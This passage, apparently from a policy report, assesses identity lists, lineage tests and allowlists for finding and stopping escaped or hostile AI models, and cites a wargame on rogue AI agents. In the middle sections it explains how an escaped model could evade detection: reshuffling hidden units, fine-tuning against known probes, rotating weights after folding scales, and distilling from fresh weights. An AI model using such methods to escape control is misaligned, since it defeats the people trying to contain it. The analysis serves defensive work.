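The delay includes the time it takes to find the file, judge it and distribute the new entry. Finding the file can take a while. Hugging Face at first did not know which model was responsible for the July 2026 attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*.

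Distribution can be quick. The IWF updates its list of web addresses twice a day and removes dead entries the same day. It adds an average of 1,212 addresses a day and lists about 6,923 at any time, so an entry stays for about 5.7 days on average. The wait of up to 12 hours for the next update is short by comparison. The delay before an analyst finds the page is additional and may be much longer.

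Public lists sometimes lag behind other evidence. *TIBlender* (2026) describes a program that searches social media for signs of attacks, such as malicious web addresses and newly exploited software flaws. Over 31 days, it found 1,126 signs that also appeared on six public lists, 18.7% of them before the lists had them. The lists were at least as fast for the rest.

The average lifetime of files can make a list look more effective than it is. Suppose half of a group's files last one day and half last 59 days, for an average of 30. With a two-day delay, the defender catches 95% of the total days of use but never matches half of the files, which is a serious failure if one day is enough to do the damage.

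The formula also assumes that the group keeps using the file where someone will check it. An escaped copy of Tansy that reshuffles its hidden units for each new machine breaks this assumption. If each file runs for 90 days and the delay is two days, the formula gives 98%, but a listed hash matches only the file on the machine where the defender found it.

### Recognising a listed model's relatives

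A lineage test checks whether two models' weights descend from a common ancestor. It could extend a list from single files to whole model families, so that a listed model would still match after being fine-tuned or quantized.

*Training Leaves Traces*, from August 2026, tests this using only the weights. Language models consist of blocks that each calculate a correction and add it to their input. For the feed-forward part of a block, the test multiplies the outgoing weights W₂ by the incoming weights W₁:

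M = W₂W₁.

Reordering the hidden units has no effect on M, because W₂Pᵀ × PW₁ = W₂W₁. Training also gives M a component that unrelated models share, so the test subtracts it:

R = M − (tr(M) / d) I.

Here tr(M) is the sum of the numbers on M's diagonal, d is the number of rows, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For each block, the test measures how closely the two models' remainders R point in the same direction, then averages the results. The score is 1 for identical models and about 0 for unrelated ones.

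Against Meta's Llama 2, the chat version scored 0.995 and Vicuna, a chatbot that other developers made from Llama 2, scored 0.996. Code Llama, which was trained much further on program code, scored 0.336. Seven separately trained models with the same architecture all scored 0.0004 or less.

The three relatives are ordinary chat and coding models. If a defender listed Llama 2 because of one hostile copy, all three would match. The score is also the same in both directions, so the test cannot show which model came first. If a criminal fine-tunes Tansy and a defender lists the result, the university's unmodified copy and the insurance company's version will both match.

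Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a second method in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, published in October. They run 200 short texts, called probes, through both models. For each layer, they measure how strongly it changes the model's internal values, how this differs from the layer before, and how far the values have moved from where they started. They then compare the two models' measurements.

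Tang and colleagues tested 56 models from seven families, which gave 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated ones. At a threshold of 0.5, their method classified every pair correctly. Three older methods, which compare the models' internal values directly, identified all the related pairs but also classified most or all of the unrelated pairs as related. Tang and colleagues attribute this partly to a statistical bias, which can give two sets of random numbers a similarity of 0.976, and partly to models developing similar internal values when trained on similar material.

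A perfect result on 672 pairs is weak support for deleting anything. By the rule in the previous section, the rate of false matches could be as high as 3/672, or 0.45%, which would mean about 4,500 in a scan of a million unrelated models. This limit assumes that the pairs are independent, but they all come from the same seven families. *Training Leaves Traces* sets its threshold at the highest score among known unrelated models. With seven such models, this guarantees only that another unrelated model has at most a one in eight chance of exceeding the threshold. The wide gap between the scores suggests that the true rate is much lower, but seven models are too few to estimate it.

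A target may be able to defeat both tests. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned two models to evade their method. The similarity fell almost to −1, the lowest possible value, on probes the attacker knew, but stayed above 0.5 on the owner's secret probes, so the method depends on keeping those probes secret. A hunter/killer AI that carried them would expose them to whoever controlled the machines it entered. Testing a captured copy on the defender's own computer would be safer.

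*Training Leaves Traces* acknowledges that its score would stop working if someone rotated the values that pass between layers. It describes such a rotation as impractical for common models because they multiply those values by learned scales, which the rotation would disturb. But a program can first fold the scales into the next layer's weights without changing the model's outputs, so this obstacle looks weaker than the paper suggests.

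The two papers also define a model family differently. Tang and colleagues include distilled versions among a model's relatives. *Training Leaves Traces* counts a distilled student as unrelated if it started from fresh weights, and such students score only about 0.002 on its test, even when they imitate the teacher well. A target willing to put the resources into distillation could therefore leave its family as that test defines it.

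Both tests need access to the model's internals, so a customer cannot run either on "Swift Assistant". They also cannot identify a model that an unknown group has trained from scratch, because no related model is on the list.

### Acting against everything that is not on the list

A defender can reach unknown adversaries by keeping an allowlist and targeting anything without an approved identifier, including models that nobody has examined. This avoids the third premise completely, but it also targets every innocent model that nobody has approved.

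An allowlist of the 2,875 much-downloaded models that Longpre and colleagues counted on Hugging Face would cover about half of all downloads. But more than 848,000 of the 851,000 models they studied would be unlisted, and therefore targets.

Whether this error is acceptable depends on what happens to the target. Let p be the chance that an unlisted model is hostile, B the harm that stopping a hostile model prevents, and C the harm of stopping an innocent one. On average, acting does more good than harm if

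pB > (1 − p)C, which means p > C / (B + C).

Suppose a hostile model would do $1 million of damage. The table gives invented costs for three ways of stopping an innocent one.

| Action | Cost to an innocent owner (C) | Act if the chance of hostility is above |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse it access to a service | $10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Pause it for an hour | $500 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Delete it | $50,000 | 1 in 21 |

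In the earlier example of compulsory attestation, a silent machine had a 1 in 7,000 chance of being hostile when 30% of honest machines answered, and a 1 in 100 chance when 99% did. Refusing access would be worthwhile in both cases, pausing only in the second, and deletion in neither. Friend-or-foe systems have the same problem, since an aircraft that fails to answer may still be friendly.

The strongest argument for destroying unlisted models is that a hostile one could do far more than $1 million of damage. If stopping one hostile model prevented $10 billion of damage, deleting a model would be worthwhile even at a 1 in 200,000 chance that it was hostile. The damage could be larger still in the kind of emergency that Vermeer considers.

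But deleting one copy of a spreading AI prevents little if many others survive, so B is the value of removing that copy, not of ending the emergency. To end it, the defender would have to reach nearly every hostile copy. Copies running an unaltered, approved model would escape because they would be on the allowlist. The defender would also have destroyed most of the world's harmless derivatives. The measure would then start to resemble the internet shutdown that Vermeer discusses, with an exemption for approved models.

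Refusing access is much easier to defend. A bank, for example, might refuse access to a computer that does not attest, and the owner of a harmless model can apply for approval. But the refused model keeps running, so the bank has protected only its own systems.

### Listing operators and signing keys

A list can name a party instead of a model. The third premise is false for a list of signing keys, because any new model that a listed group signs with the same key also matches the list.

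A list of operators can include only known groups, so it misses any that nobody has investigated. A listed group can also evade it by changing its key or renting machines under another name. Adding an operator to the list requires working out who was behind an attack, which governments may find very hard in an emergency.

RAND's exercise gives some idea of what they would need. Across the four runs, 50 people took part, including current and former US officials. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and the players did not know who was responsible. Smith and colleagues report that the players wanted very different responses depending on the culprit:

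- If China had done it, they saw an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for example around Taiwan.
- If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China.
- If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks.

The players thought it would be very difficult to mobilise against China while seeking its close cooperation, so they wanted a way to find out quickly where the AI agents came from, who owned them, and whether the attack was deliberate. Some also wanted to capture copies of the model for study. A hash list could help with part of this if the agents ran a known file, but it would not show who had launched them or why.

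Players also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and drones. None of these requires a match with an identity list, although isolating a data centre would also cut off its other customers.

In the second half, the organisers told the players that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. In all four runs the players wanted to strike back at the agents but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They knew what kind of adversary they faced but still had no way to hit it precisely.

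The exercise shows what informed people wanted under pressure, but not which measures would work. Its designers also withheld the culprit's identity in the first half, which would have drawn attention to attribution. Even so, the players struggled to decide whom to act against, and they would have had to decide that before anyone could compile a list.

### Where identity lists work well

Identity lists work best when the file's identity is itself the reason to act, as with stolen copies of a developer's unreleased weights. The developer can hash the weights before any theft and give the hash to hosting companies, so there is no delay in listing them.

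A lineage test also works better here than with Tansy. Outsiders have had no legitimate chance to fine-tune an unreleased model, so a relative on someone else's server is strong evidence of theft. Tang and colleagues designed their method for stolen weights. Their measurements are less than 0.3 megabytes even for a model with a trillion weights, so a developer could give them to a hosting company without handing over the model. The company would also need the secret probes, and the developer would have to exclude its own released models if they share an ancestor with the stolen one.

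Recalls are another good use. If Tansy's developer found a hidden fault in one release, it could publish the hashes of the affected files and ask users to replace them. Most users would want to know and would have no reason to disguise their copies. With a lineage test, the insurance company could also learn that its fine-tuned version might have inherited the fault. A false match would lead to an unnecessary test, which is much less harmful than losing the model.

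Once a model hub has removed a harmful model, it can use the file's hash to block anyone else from uploading it, as image services do with the IWF's list. If the hub hashes the tensors separately, editing the description won't get the file through. A determined uploader can still alter the weights, but the hub will stop the many people who upload the same file again. Anyone it refuses by mistake can appeal.

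Hashes are also useful when responding to an attack. Bianco distinguishes hashes received from other organisations from "first-party hashes", which a defender takes from malware on its own network. If one computer has the file, others on the same network may well have it too. After an escape, the company behind "Swift Assistant" could hash any weight file that the instance had left on one of its servers, then search its other servers for matching files, except those where the company itself runs Tansy. This would find every copy that the instance had not altered, and the company would already have the access it needed to remove them.
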